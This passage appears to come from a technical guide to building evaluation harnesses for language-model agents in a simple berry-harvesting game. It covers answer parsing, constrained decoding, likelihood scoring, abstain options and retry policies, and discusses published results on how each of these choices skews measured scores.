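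A harness can keep most of the benefit of lenient parsing by trying the strict rule first and logging which rule produced each action. In the example, the experimenter could then find all eight errors by checking only the 17 actions from the last-match search.

### How much the parser changes the score

The best measurements come from question answering, where researchers can compare each extracted answer with a known correct one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 open models on 15 tasks with their "Final answer:" regex. Larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors, but there were large exceptions. On maths problems with free-form answers, the regex failed on more than 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and around 20% of those from the smaller Qwen-3 32B. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage, failure rates for medium and large models were often near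 zero.

They then compared the regex scores with labels from another language model, which judged whether each reply was correct regardless of its format. The table splits the difference in accuracy into points due to failed extraction and points due to the comparison after extraction. The last column gives the average change in rank among the 36 models.

| Model and task type | Change in accuracy under regex | From extraction | From comparison | Change in rank |
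| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 70B, free-form maths | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, free-form maths | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 | up 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

The regex failed to extract an answer from over 60% of Llama-3 70B's maths replies, which lowered the model's score by 29 points. This implies that fewer than half of the unreadable replies contained a correct answer. Counting them all as wrong understates the model's ability, but assuming they were correct as often as the readable ones could overstate it.

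A low extraction failure rate doesn't guarantee that correct answers are accepted. With Qwen-3 32B, the regex found the multiple-choice answer almost every time, but the exact comparison then rejected many correct ones. The equivalent in the berry game is a parser that finds the "Action:" line but rejects it because M wrote "move right" instead of 4.

The labelling model agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time, so errors in the labels could easily produce a difference as small as Gemma-3 4B's gain of 0.3 points in the table. The losses of 20 or 30 points are far too large for label errors to explain.

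Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose replacing the regex with a small trained classifier that compares each reply with the correct answer. On a set of competition maths problems, the classifier's output matched the labels 93.7% of the time, against 73.3% for the regex. A game harness can't use the classifier in this form, because the harness is meant to identify which action the model chose, and there is no correct answer to compare the reply with.

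Nguyen and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the parser's effect, because they applied different parsers to the same reasoning. One parser looked for the phrase "answer is:", and the other was a larger language model, Qwen3-32B. These are their results on grade-school maths problems with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Replies the phrase parser could read | Accuracy, phrase parser | Accuracy, model as parser |
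| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47% | 34.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 62.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 91.7% | 89.8% |

The largest model leads the smallest by 57 points with the phrase parser, but by only 16 with a model as parser. Most of the apparent difference in mathematical ability therefore came from how often the models wrote the expected phrase. The three models rank in the same order either way, but estimates based on the phrase parser's scores would greatly overestimate how much ability grows with size.

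In the bottom row, where the phrase parser could read every reply, using a language model instead lowered accuracy by about two points. The language model helped with messy replies but seems to have introduced a few errors when parsing clean ones.

Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. The figures above are averages over nine versions of the prompt. For Qwen3-1.7B, the standard deviation across those versions was 25.8 points with the phrase parser and 1.2 with the model parser. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the phrase parser's accuracy from 34.8% to 70.4%. An experimenter whose parser has a high false rejection rate should therefore try a better prompt before writing a more lenient parser.

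Neither study tested actions in a game. A short list of moves should be easier to match than free-form maths answers, so error rates may well be lower. But each error can do more harm, because a misread move changes every later state, while a misread maths answer affects only one question.

### Checking a parser

To measure a parser's errors, the experimenter draws a random sample of raw replies from each model. Someone who can't see the parser's output labels each reply with the action it states, or ⊥ if it doesn't state exactly one. Comparing these labels with the parser's output gives both error rates.

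Sampling accepted and rejected replies separately makes labelling more efficient, because rejections may be rare. Suppose the parser accepted 900 of a model's 1,000 replies and rejected 100. The labeller reads all 100 rejected replies and finds that 40 stated a clear action, so false rejections make up 4% of all replies. The labeller also reads 200 of the accepted replies and finds that 6 (3%) were assigned the wrong action, which suggests about 27 false acceptances among the 900.

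The second estimate is uncertain, because 6 errors in 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. Even finding no errors in 100 replies would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. A small sample is therefore useful for detecting a broken parser, but not for showing that a parser is nearly perfect.

Each model needs its own estimates of parser error. A parser that misreads 5% of replies from every model may leave a comparison roughly intact, but one that misreads 1% from one model and 20% from another can reverse it. Each prompt needs its own estimates too. Zhao, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *VLN-MME*, tested models on navigation tasks and found that asking one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to reason step by step lowered its success rate from 27.5% to 21% on one type of task. They attribute such drops to poor use of context and report that the models could follow basic format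 instructions. That may be right, but longer replies also mention more directions that the model doesn't take, and the parser may have mistaken some of these for the model's choice. Parser error rates for both prompts would help to rule this out.

The labels should record the action itself, not only whether the parser was right, because parsing errors often produce some actions more than others. In a study of restraint, it may hardly matter if a parser misreads "three berries left" as a move to the left, but misreading "I won't harvest" as "harvest" would ruin the study even if the overall error rate were low.

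Labelling thousands of replies by hand is slow, but a language model can do most of it once people have checked its labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did this with 3,212 annotations from 11 people. The check has to use replies from the same game and models, because high agreement on exam questions doesn't guarantee high agreement on moves.

The last test is to recalculate the scores with a second parser, preferably of a different type, because similar parsers can make the same mistakes. For independent questions, the saved replies are all that is needed. In a game, the saved replies are valid only up to the first turn on which the parsers disagree, because the game would continue differently from there.

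The experimenter can begin by measuring how often the two parsers disagree on the saved replies. If they never disagree, the scores will be the same. If they disagree on 5% of replies, independently from one reply to the next, a game in which M takes 20 turns has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of containing at least one disagreement. Most games would then need replaying with the second parser. If the two sets of games lead to different conclusions, the result depends on the parser, and the hand labels can help show which parser is closer to what the model wrote.

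## Restricting the model to legal actions

An experimenter who controls how the software picks tokens can restrict M to the listed actions, rather than parsing a reply after M has written it. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that don't fit a listed action as M writes. Likelihood scoring skips the writing and compares the probabilities M gives the listed actions. Either method produces an executable action on nearly every turn, but it can also change which action M takes.

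### Blocking tokens one at a time

Constrained decoding gives probability zero to every token that would break a required format. The berry game's format is the word "Action", a colon, a space and one digit from 0 to 5. Software often represents such a format as a finite-state machine. In the standard definition, which Nguyen and colleagues use, the machine has a set of states, an alphabet, a rule that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state, and a set of accepting states in which the text may end. The berry format needs ten states, one at the start and one after each of its nine characters, and only the last is accepting. (JSON can nest objects inside objects, so a full JSON grammar also needs a memory for open brackets.)

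Because the model writes tokens and not single characters, the software has to work out which tokens fit each state. If the vocabulary contains "A", "Act" and "Action", all three fit the start state. Generation then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software sets the probability to zero for every token that doesn't fit the current state. This step is called masking.
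3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalising.
4. It draws a token and moves the machine to the matching state. The token that ends the reply is available only in an accepting state.

Write w for the text so far and v for a possible next token. The new probability is

p_C(v | w) = p(v | w) / Z(w) if v fits, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(w) is the total probability that the model gave to all the tokens that fit.

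Suppose M has written "Action: " and the next token should be a digit. In this invented example, the middle columns show the effect of masking for a berry cell, where all six actions are legal, and for an empty cell, where harvesting is illegal. Before masking, M gives the same probabilities for both cells because it doesn't account for the berries being gone.

| Next token | M's own probability | After masking, berry cell | After masking, empty cell |
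| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (harvest) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 (right) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0.02 each | 0.025 each | 0.10 each |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The last column requires the harness to rebuild the set of allowed actions every turn. The harness reads the action mask for the current state, finds a zero for harvest, and changes the permitted digits from 0–5 to 0–4. A format fixed at the start of the game would ensure that M chose a listed action, but M could still choose to harvest an empty cell.

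In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) use software that rebuilds the constraint from each input. Their models copy out a text and put labels around certain parts of it, such as names. At every step, the software allows only tokens that continue the original text exactly or form a valid label. The constraint held in all but about 56 of 255,312 runs (0.022%). Each time it failed, a reasoning model had run out of tokens or never finished its reasoning, so it gave no complete answer. Constrained decoding therefore doesn't rule out truncated output, although a reply as short as "Action: 5" is unlikely to be cut off once it has begun.

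Faults in the constraint can be hard to notice. Štulc and Drchal had to add three special rules for cases such as an input that already contained the bracket they used to open a label. Without these rules, each case produced plausible but wrong output and no error message. A game harness needs testing for similar faults, especially with tokens that combine a space with a digit. A harness that allows "5" but blocks " 5" may block the form that M would normally use.

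### Function calling

Many language models run on a provider's servers, where an experimenter can't edit the token probabilities directly. The usual substitute is function calling. The harness sends the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model replies with a function name and arguments, usually as JSON, and the harness carries out the call. For the berry game, the list could contain one function for each of the six actions, or a single function called "act" with a field that accepts integers from 0 to 5.

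Function calling does not always involve constrained decoding. Providers train models to produce calls in the right form, and some also offer a strict mode that enforces the schema during generation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that without such a mode, the model generates the call like any other text, so nothing guarantees its structure. Depending on the settings, the model may also answer in prose without making a call.

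Models can still produce invalid output when they choose actions through function calling. The standard language-model agent among the templates for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, works this way, according to documentation from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The agent must return exactly one valid name, either RESET or one of ACTION1 to ACTION6. The reference code strips spaces from the ends of the response and passes on the rest. If the response is empty, contains extra commentary or names an action that doesn't exist, the code raises an error and the game ends. ARC Prize suggests that developers extract the action with a regular expression, substitute another action when that fails, and log the bad response.

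A strict schema would prevent those errors, but it wouldn't ensure that the actions are legal. If the harness offers the same six functions on every turn, M can make a well-formed call to harvest an empty cell. To prevent this, the harness has to remove "harvest" from the list on that turn, just as it would remove the digit 5 from the allowed tokens.

### How masking can reverse a preference

Masking checks whether a token can begin a legal action, but not how likely the model is to finish that action. This can distort the result.

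Suppose a game accepts only "go left" and "stay". M starts its reply with "go" with probability 0.5, "stay" with probability 0.4, and something illegal with probability 0.1. After "go", M writes "left" with probability 0.1 and illegal text, such as "fishing", with probability 0.9. Without any constraint, M writes "go left" with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and "stay" with probability 0.4, so it is eight times as likely to stay as to go left.

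With masking, the software first removes the illegal openings and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.9. This raises "go" to 0.56 and "stay" to 0.44. If the software then draws "go", "left" is the only permitted continuation, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1.

| Action | M's own probability | Masking step by step | M's legal replies only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "go left" | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
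| "stay" | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The right-hand column shows each of M's own probabilities divided by their total, 0.45, which gives the distribution of M's actions among replies that were already legal. M stays in 89% of those replies, but with masking it moves 56% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero makes this worse, because "go" is the most likely first token and M then goes left every time.

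This appears to conflict with a theorem in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Thinking Before Constraining* with some of the same authors. The theorem states that masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer, provided that the constraint permits that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. This is because the masked probability of an answer equals its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along the way, and no Z is greater than 1.

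The example satisfies the theorem. If "stay" is correct, masking raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.44, but it raises the probability of "go left" far more, from 0.05 to 0.56. The theorem compares masking with a harness that counts every illegal reply as wrong. Compared with a harness that resamples until it gets a legal reply, masking lowers the probability of "stay" from 0.89 to 0.44. The second comparison matters more to an experimenter who wants to measure M's preferences.

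The distortion occurs only when the software permits an opening that M would usually continue in an illegal way. If every action is a single digit after the same fixed words, and generation stops at the digit, masking preserves the ratios between the legal actions. Numbered actions are therefore safer than names such as "move left" and "move right", because M might follow "move" with "towards the berries".

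### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction called grammar-aligned decoding. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, it uses a quantity called expected future grammaticality. For a partial reply w, this is the probability c(w) that the model, left to finish the reply on its own, would produce something the grammar permits. The corrected probability of the next token v is proportional to

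p(v | w) × c(wv),

where wv is the text after adding v. In the example, c("go") is 0.1 and c("stay") is 1. The weights are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which give the desired 0.11 and 0.89.

For longer texts, nobody knows c in advance because there are too many possible endings to check. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from failures. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the procedure as a form of sampling without replacement. The software draws a reply and, if it is illegal, records it, subtracts its probability from the model's distribution and draws again. If "go fishing" accounted for all the illegal text after "go", a single failure would remove 0.45 from "go" and leave the correct 0.05. But if that 0.45 were spread over thousands of endings, the software would have to discover them one by one, and the method would be hardly faster than ordinary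 resampling.

*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares ASAp with two other approaches that also converge to the correct distribution. One repeatedly edits a complete reply and can converge quickly on structured tasks. The other keeps many partial replies at once, which suits graphics processors but uses more memory. These methods were designed for code and other outputs with far too many legal forms to list. A game with six actions is easier to handle because the software can calculate each action's probability directly.

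### Scoring every action

In likelihood scoring, the harness gives the model the prompt followed by one candidate action and reads off the probability of each token in that action. It scores every candidate this way, then submits the best one or samples in proportion to the scores. Since the harness only considers listed actions, the model can't produce a malformed one.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used this method to control a kitchen robot, in a system called SayCan. They found that careful prompting alone still produced some actions the robot couldn't perform and some text that was hard to split into steps. So they gave the robot a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "find a sponge", and had a language model score each description as the next step in carrying out a user's request. A separate trained function estimated whether the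 skill would succeed in the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplied the two and chose

the skill with the highest p(description | request) × p(success | current state, description).

For example, suppose someone asks for an apple and none is in view. The language model gives "pick up the apple" 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3, but their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first. After each step, the system adds the chosen skill to the prompt and scores the list again, until it chooses "done". Across 101 tasks in a real kitchen, taking the chances of success into account nearly doubled performance.

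An action mask is a simpler version of the success estimate, with 1 for legal actions and 0 for illegal ones. Likelihood scoring doesn't check whether an action is legal, so without a mask or a success estimate, M could choose to harvest an empty cell.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, turned the scores into a policy that they could train with rewards from the environment. Their system, TWOSOME, played a cooking game and a household simulator. For an action a made up of tokens w₁ to w_N, the score in state s is

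p(a | s) = p(w₁ | s) × p(w₂ | s, w₁) × ... × p(w_N | s, w₁, ..., w_N−1),

and the probability of choosing a is its score divided by the total for all candidates. Applied to the earlier example, this gives "go left" 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11, which is exactly the result that masking failed to produce.

The score for the candidate "stay" also covers every longer reply that begins with that word, such as "stay away from T and go right". The harness can avoid this by including the end-of-reply token in each candidate's score.

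### Several ways to say the same thing

The score of a single wording can understate an action's total probability under M. For example, on a berry cell M might write "stay" with probability 0.25, "harvest" with 0.15, "pick a berry" with 0.12 and "take one" with 0.08. A harness that scores only "stay" and "harvest" would select "stay", even though the three harvesting phrases have a combined probability of 0.35.

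The fix is to add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that mean the same action. This is the same sum as for a parser, except that the harness must list the texts in advance. It can never list them all, and an action with ten listed phrases has an advantage over one with two. The same word can also be tokenized in more than one way, such as "harvest" as a single token or as "har" followed by "vest", although the model usually gives most of the probability to one of them.

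A prompt that asks for a digit largely avoids the problem, because M is then unlikely to use any other wording. The experimenter should still check the total probability of the listed texts. The missing texts can hardly change the result if that total is 95%, but if it is 3%, the scores may only compare texts that M would almost never write.

### The effect of length

Every extra token multiplies the score by a number less than 1, so long descriptions tend to score lower than short ones. Suppose one action has a single token with probability 0.2, and another has four tokens with probability 0.6 each. The longer action's score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13, so the shorter one scores higher. A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to taking their geometric mean. The longer action then scores 0.6 and the shorter one 0.2.

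| | One token at 0.2 | Four tokens at 0.6 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total probability | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Chance of selection by total | 61% | 39% |
| Mean per token | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Chance of selection by mean | 25% | 75% |

Tan and colleagues found that the per-token mean overcorrects. In the cooking game, the word "chop" consisted of two tokens, "ch" and "op". The model usually gave "ch" a probability between 0 and 20%, but once "ch" was in place, "op" followed with a probability of 90% to 99%. The second token therefore contained almost no information about whether chopping was a good idea.

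If "ch" has probability 0.1 and "op" 0.95, their product is 0.095 but their geometric mean per token is 0.31. Ranked by that mean, "chop" would beat a one-token action at 0.2 only because the vocabulary splits it into two tokens. Tan and colleagues therefore preferred to divide the log-probability by the number of words, which leaves "chop" at 0.095. This worked better in their training runs, but it still favours long phrases whose later words are predictable, such as "the" in "pick up the tomato".

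The total has the clearest meaning of the three, because it preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the listed texts. The averages may well choose better actions, but they don't describe how often M would write each one. If the choice of average changes the conclusion, the experimenter is mostly measuring how the actions are described. Giving every action a one-token label removes the difference in length. M may still give some labels higher probability whatever they stand for, which the experimenter can test by shuffling the labels between games.

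Small changes in wording also affect an action's score. Tan and colleagues report that leaving out "the" in "pick up the tomato" made the probability of "tomato" extremely low, and that models favour words that already appear in the prompt. They recommend mentioning the objects involved in preferred actions. This is reasonable for training a good player, but it gives M a hint in a test of what it would choose by itself. Rewards during training can also correct an unfair starting score, which can't happen in an evaluation without training.

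Despite these problems, action probabilities can contain a lot of information about behaviour. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) had 100 open models score the same 10,388 recorded steps from a text-based household simulator. They subtracted each model's average score, which reflects its overall confidence. This left the pattern of which actions the model rated likely in which situations, which they used to predict how often it would succeed at new tasks in the simulator. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the measured success rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size and 0.20 for predictions from the average score alone.

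Recalculating the scores with a grammar constraint barely changed the pattern. This suggests that the constraint did little harm in that setting, though large changes on a few steps could go unnoticed in a summary of thousands.

### Does the format make decisions worse?

A constraint could also make M choose badly by interfering with its reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started much of this debate by finding that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON structure than when they reasoned freely. Critics, including the company dottxt, replied that the comparison was unfair because the two groups of models had received different prompts. Three papers from 2026 provide better evidence and disagree less than their titles suggest.

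In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on sums, logic puzzles and similar tasks. Each model attempted 1,000 problems in five formats. In one, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. In another, constrained decoding forced the model to give only an answer, in a fixed JSON form.

| | JSON by prompt only | JSON by constrained decoding |
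| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid form | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in a usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid form but wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The constraint nearly halved the share of correct answers. But many of the correct answers in the left-hand column were in a form software couldn't use, so the share of usable correct answers fell by only one point. In a game, the score might therefore hardly change, while almost all the failures that used to appear in the log as malformed output would now look like bad decisions.

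Accuracy may have fallen because the constraint left the models no room to reason before answering. With only a prompt, they got 32.2% of the sums right, but just 3.3% were both right and usable, probably because the models were working through the sums in text that broke the format. Under the constraint, accuracy on the sums dropped to 5.3%. The effect varied between models. SmolLM2 became more accurate, while a larger model with 3 billion parameters dropped from 39.0% to 23.7%.

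In Ray's most striking result, the share of calendar entries a model created correctly fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under constrained decoding, even though both formats gave valid JSON every time. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. In one case, the model entered 180 minutes instead of the requested 30.

Masking alone probably doesn't explain this drop. If all the replies were already valid, a mask that permits every valid reply should not change the model's behavior. The decoder may have enforced something narrower than the checker did, such as a particular order or spacing, or the software may have had a fault. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which program ran the model, and one of the two programs needed a repair before it worked at all. The drop is weak evidence that constraints in general harm judgment, though it is a good reason to test a constrained harness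 against an unconstrained one.

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) varied how much a model could reason before it acted. In each of 200 tasks, the model had to pick the right function from two to four options and fill in its arguments. In the constrained version, the model reasoned freely, and the software then scored every function name by its total log-probability and inserted the highest-scoring one. The model wrote the arguments without constraint. The table shows how many tasks the model got completely right.

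| Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B, free | Qwen2.5-1.5B, constrained name | Qwen2.5-7B, free | Qwen2.5-7B, constrained name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% | 33.5% |

Both models performed better with a little reasoning but worse with a lot. The constraint helped most when the reasoning was too long, partly because the models had begun to invent functions that weren't on the list. But with 32 tokens of reasoning, the constraint lowered the larger model's score by 19 points.

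The constrained 7B model picked the right function in every one of those tasks, so the loss came entirely from errors in the arguments. Qi attributes these errors to the inserted name disrupting what the model wrote next. That explanation is incomplete, because a language model's predictions depend on the preceding tokens, regardless of who wrote them. The inserted text must have differed from what the model would have written, perhaps in its spacing or field names. The same model scored 83.0% when Qi ended the prompt with "Function:" and let it write the name itself.

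The berry game's actions take no arguments, so the closest comparison is the choice of function. The constrained 1.5B model chose the wrong function in 24.5% of tasks without reasoning, but in only 1.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning. The constraint alone did little to improve the model's choices, but it did them no visible harm when the model reasoned first.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same and changed only the decoding. They also separated constraints on form, such as valid JSON, from constraints on content, such as "exactly four letters". In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. These are the results when models reasoned freely before giving a constrained answer:

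| Model | No constraint | Form only | Form and content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The constraint on form made little difference because these models already followed the format. The constraint on content raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by 17.4 points, the largest gain from this kind of constraint in the study. An action mask also constrains content, so it should raise a player's score similarly.

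Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. In one reply, the model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". The four-letter limit turned this into "aady", which matches the listed letters but hides the model's mistake. Similarly, a mask that turns an attempt to harvest an empty cell into a sensible move improves the score without improving M's understanding of the game.

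Some of the reported gains also depend on how strictly the unconstrained replies were parsed. On grade-school maths with reasoning inside JSON, Gemma2-9B scored 0% without a constraint and 86.7% with one, but the parser could read only 0.2% of the unconstrained replies. Nguyen and colleagues counted valid JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers, which many parsers would remove. A more lenient parser would probably have narrowed the gap.

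A constraint can still do harm if it doesn't match the prompt. In another test, the prompt specified the labels "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews, but the decoder permitted only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. A berry-game harness has the same problem if the prompt calls for numbers and the mask allows only names. And if a bug leaves the best action out of the mask, M can't choose it.

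### Reasoning first

The evidence fairly consistently supports letting the model reason without restrictions and constraining only its final answer. Ray calls this "reason free, constrain late". In a smaller test with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this design, compared with 26.8% when the constraint applied from the start.

Nguyen and colleagues used this design in *Thinking Before Constraining*, with a trigger in the model's reply that switched the constraint on. On grade-school maths, Llama3-8B scored 48.9% when it had to reason inside JSON and 77.9% with the delayed constraint. The penalty for reasoning inside JSON was much smaller for Gemma2-9B, which scored 84.2% inside JSON and 86.9% with the delayed constraint.

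If an opening brace triggers the constraint, a model that uses a brace in the middle of its reasoning gets cut off. Using the token that normally ends the reply as the trigger avoids this, because the model has then ended its reasoning itself. In the berry game, M could write its reasoning and stop, and the harness would then add "Action: " and let M choose one permitted digit.

None of these tests involved a game, and all used open models of modest size. Larger models make fewer formatting errors and may lose less by answering in a fixed form, but we can't tell from these studies how much less. Whether a model reasons before answering probably matters more than the choice of decoder, so agents being compared should have the same opportunity to reason.

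### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that a completed answer has a valid form. It guarantees a legal action only if the mask reflects the current rules and state, and even then the action may not be the one to which M gave the highest probability. On the empty cell in the first example, M gave 60% of its probability to harvesting and 12% to moving right. After masking, it moved right 60% of the time. The log would show mostly moves to the right, although without the mask M's most frequent output would have been to harvest berries that weren't there.

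The validity rate also doesn't measure M's reliability under a mask, because it will be close to 100% for any model. A better measure is Z, the share of probability that M gave to permitted tokens before masking. In the example, Z is 0.80 on the berry cell and 0.20 on the empty one. A low Z means the action resulted mostly from the mask rather than from M's original probabilities. The harness can record Z on every turn with almost no extra computation if it has access to those probabilities.

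The harness can instead enforce the list of actions but not the rules of the game. M can then output any digit from 0 to 5, and the harness records an illegal action when M outputs the harvest action for an empty cell. This suits a study of whether M tracks the state of the game. Masking illegal actions as well is fairer when the other player is a trained policy with the same mask built in.

### Leaving room to refuse

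A model that can write only digits can't refuse. Suppose the prompt tells M to harvest everything in the patch, and M gives 97% of its probability to words that begin a refusal, 2% to action 5 (harvest) and 1% to action 0 (stay). After masking, M harvests 67% of the time and stays 33% of the time, and the log contains no sign of the refusal. This is a serious flaw in a safety test that treats M's forced choice as a free one. Likelihood scoring has the same effect, because the harness never measures how likely M was to say something else.

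The remedy is to add an abstain option to the list, such as "6: decline to choose". The environment doesn't need to support it, because the harness can intercept the 6 before calling `step`. SayCan's "done" was similarly a listed option that ended the plan instead of moving the robot. The abstain option has to appear in the prompt as well as in the mask, since M can't use 6 to abstain unless the prompt defines it.

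An abstain option changes the test slightly. M may use it to avoid a difficult decision, or because the prompt has drawn attention to it. Researchers also can't tell from a 6 alone whether M objects to the task, can't find a legal move or thinks the instructions are unclear. Letting M write its reasons before the constrained answer helps distinguish these cases, and running some games without the option shows how much it affects M's other choices.

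## Retry policies

If M writes freely, some of its replies won't yield an executable action, and the harness can ask again. A retry policy is the rule for doing so, and it has five parts:

1. the trigger, meaning which failures lead to another request
2. the number of attempts allowed on each turn
3. whether the failed reply stays in the context that M receives on the next attempt
4. the wording of any error message
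5. what happens after the last failure, which may be a fallback action, an abandoned game, or a forfeit like the one in AgentBench's card game

The effect of a retry depends on what triggered it. After a malformed reply, M only has to reword its answer, but after an illegal action it has to choose a different one, so the retry gives it a second chance at the decision. Retrying after a refusal can hide the refusal. If M refuses 90% of the time in some state, allowing ten attempts produces an action on about 65% of turns, and the log of actions makes M look willing to act most of the time.

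Software that connects to a provider's servers often has a separate retry policy for network failures. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* page gives defaults of up to five attempts and a one-second initial delay that doubles each time, so the first four waits total 15 seconds. Network failures are not evidence about M's formatting, so the harness should count them separately. The attempts allowed by the two policies multiply, so three attempts at a valid reply, with up to five connection attempts each, allow up to 15 requests on a single turn.

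According to the same page, repeating a request for text is generally safe because it changes nothing on the server. Repeating a call to `step` is not generally safe, because if the connection to the game drops just after M's harvest goes through and the harness sends the action again, M may harvest twice.

### Resampling from the same prompt

The simplest policy is to discard the failed reply and send the identical prompt again. This is rejection sampling, which draws from a distribution until a draw passes some test. The accepted actions therefore follow M's distribution conditional on the reply being valid, which can differ from the distribution of actions M chose across all replies, valid or not.

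Write q(a) for the share of M's replies that choose action a, as a careful human reader would label them, and v(a) for the share of those replies that the harness accepts. If the parser never returns a wrong action, then

P(a | valid) = q(a) v(a) / the sum of q(b) v(b) over all actions b.

When v is the same for every action, it cancels and the result is q. Otherwise, resampling favours the actions that M tends to format correctly.

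Suppose M is on a berry cell, and half its replies choose harvest and half choose stay. The harness accepts 95% of the stay replies but only 60% of the harvest replies, perhaps because M often writes "pick a berry" instead of the number. The first reply is a valid harvest with probability 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 and a valid stay with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. With unlimited retries, M harvests on 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.475) = 39% of turns instead of 50%.

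| Attempts allowed | Harvest | Stay | No valid action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0% | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 58.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 60.6% | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 38.7% | 61.3% | 0% |

The ratio of harvest to stay is the same in every row, so the number of attempts has no effect on the bias. Dropping the invalid turns from the analysis doesn't remove it either. Extra attempts reduce the number of turns that need a fallback. If the fallback is "stay", M appears to harvest 30% of the time with one attempt and 38% with three. Even with unlimited retries, a study of restraint would show M as 11 points more restrained than its replies were.

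An experimenter can correct the estimate by labelling a sample of first replies, including the failed ones, to measure v for each action. Dividing each action's share by its v gives 0.387 / 0.60 = 0.645 for harvest and 0.613 / 0.95 = 0.645 for stay, which restores the even split. This works only for replies in which a reader can identify a choice. It also can't undo the effects on the games, because every later state followed from the actions the harness submitted.

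The 1.1% in the table holds only if M is equally likely to fail in every state. Suppose instead that M fails 5% of the time on four-fifths of its turns and 92.5% of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is still 22.5%, but three attempts now leave about 16% of turns without a valid action. Success rates by attempt distinguish the two cases. If M is equally likely to fail in every state, second attempts succeed 77.5% of the time, as often as first ones. With the uneven failure rates, they succeed only 23% of the time, because most second attempts occur in the states where M nearly always fails.

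### A retry at temperature zero

If M already runs at temperature zero, sending the same prompt again will usually produce the same invalid reply. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a protocol that changes the temperature between attempts. The engine calculates the probability of each hidden state of a game and gives the language model those probabilities instead of the game's history. The model must reply with "ACTION:" and a name from the menu, and the parser accepts only an exact match. The first attempt uses a temperature of 0.3. If it fails, the harness resamples once at zero, and if that fails too, it submits a default action.

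The second reply is always the model's most likely one (apart from small variations on the provider's side), so this is not quite rejection sampling, which would draw both replies from the same distribution. In any given state, the retry nearly always works or nearly always fails. In the berry example, if M's most likely reply is a valid "stay", every failed turn becomes "stay", and M stays on 70% of turns. If its most likely reply is "I'll pick a berry", the retry never helps, and the fallback applies on 22.5% of turns.

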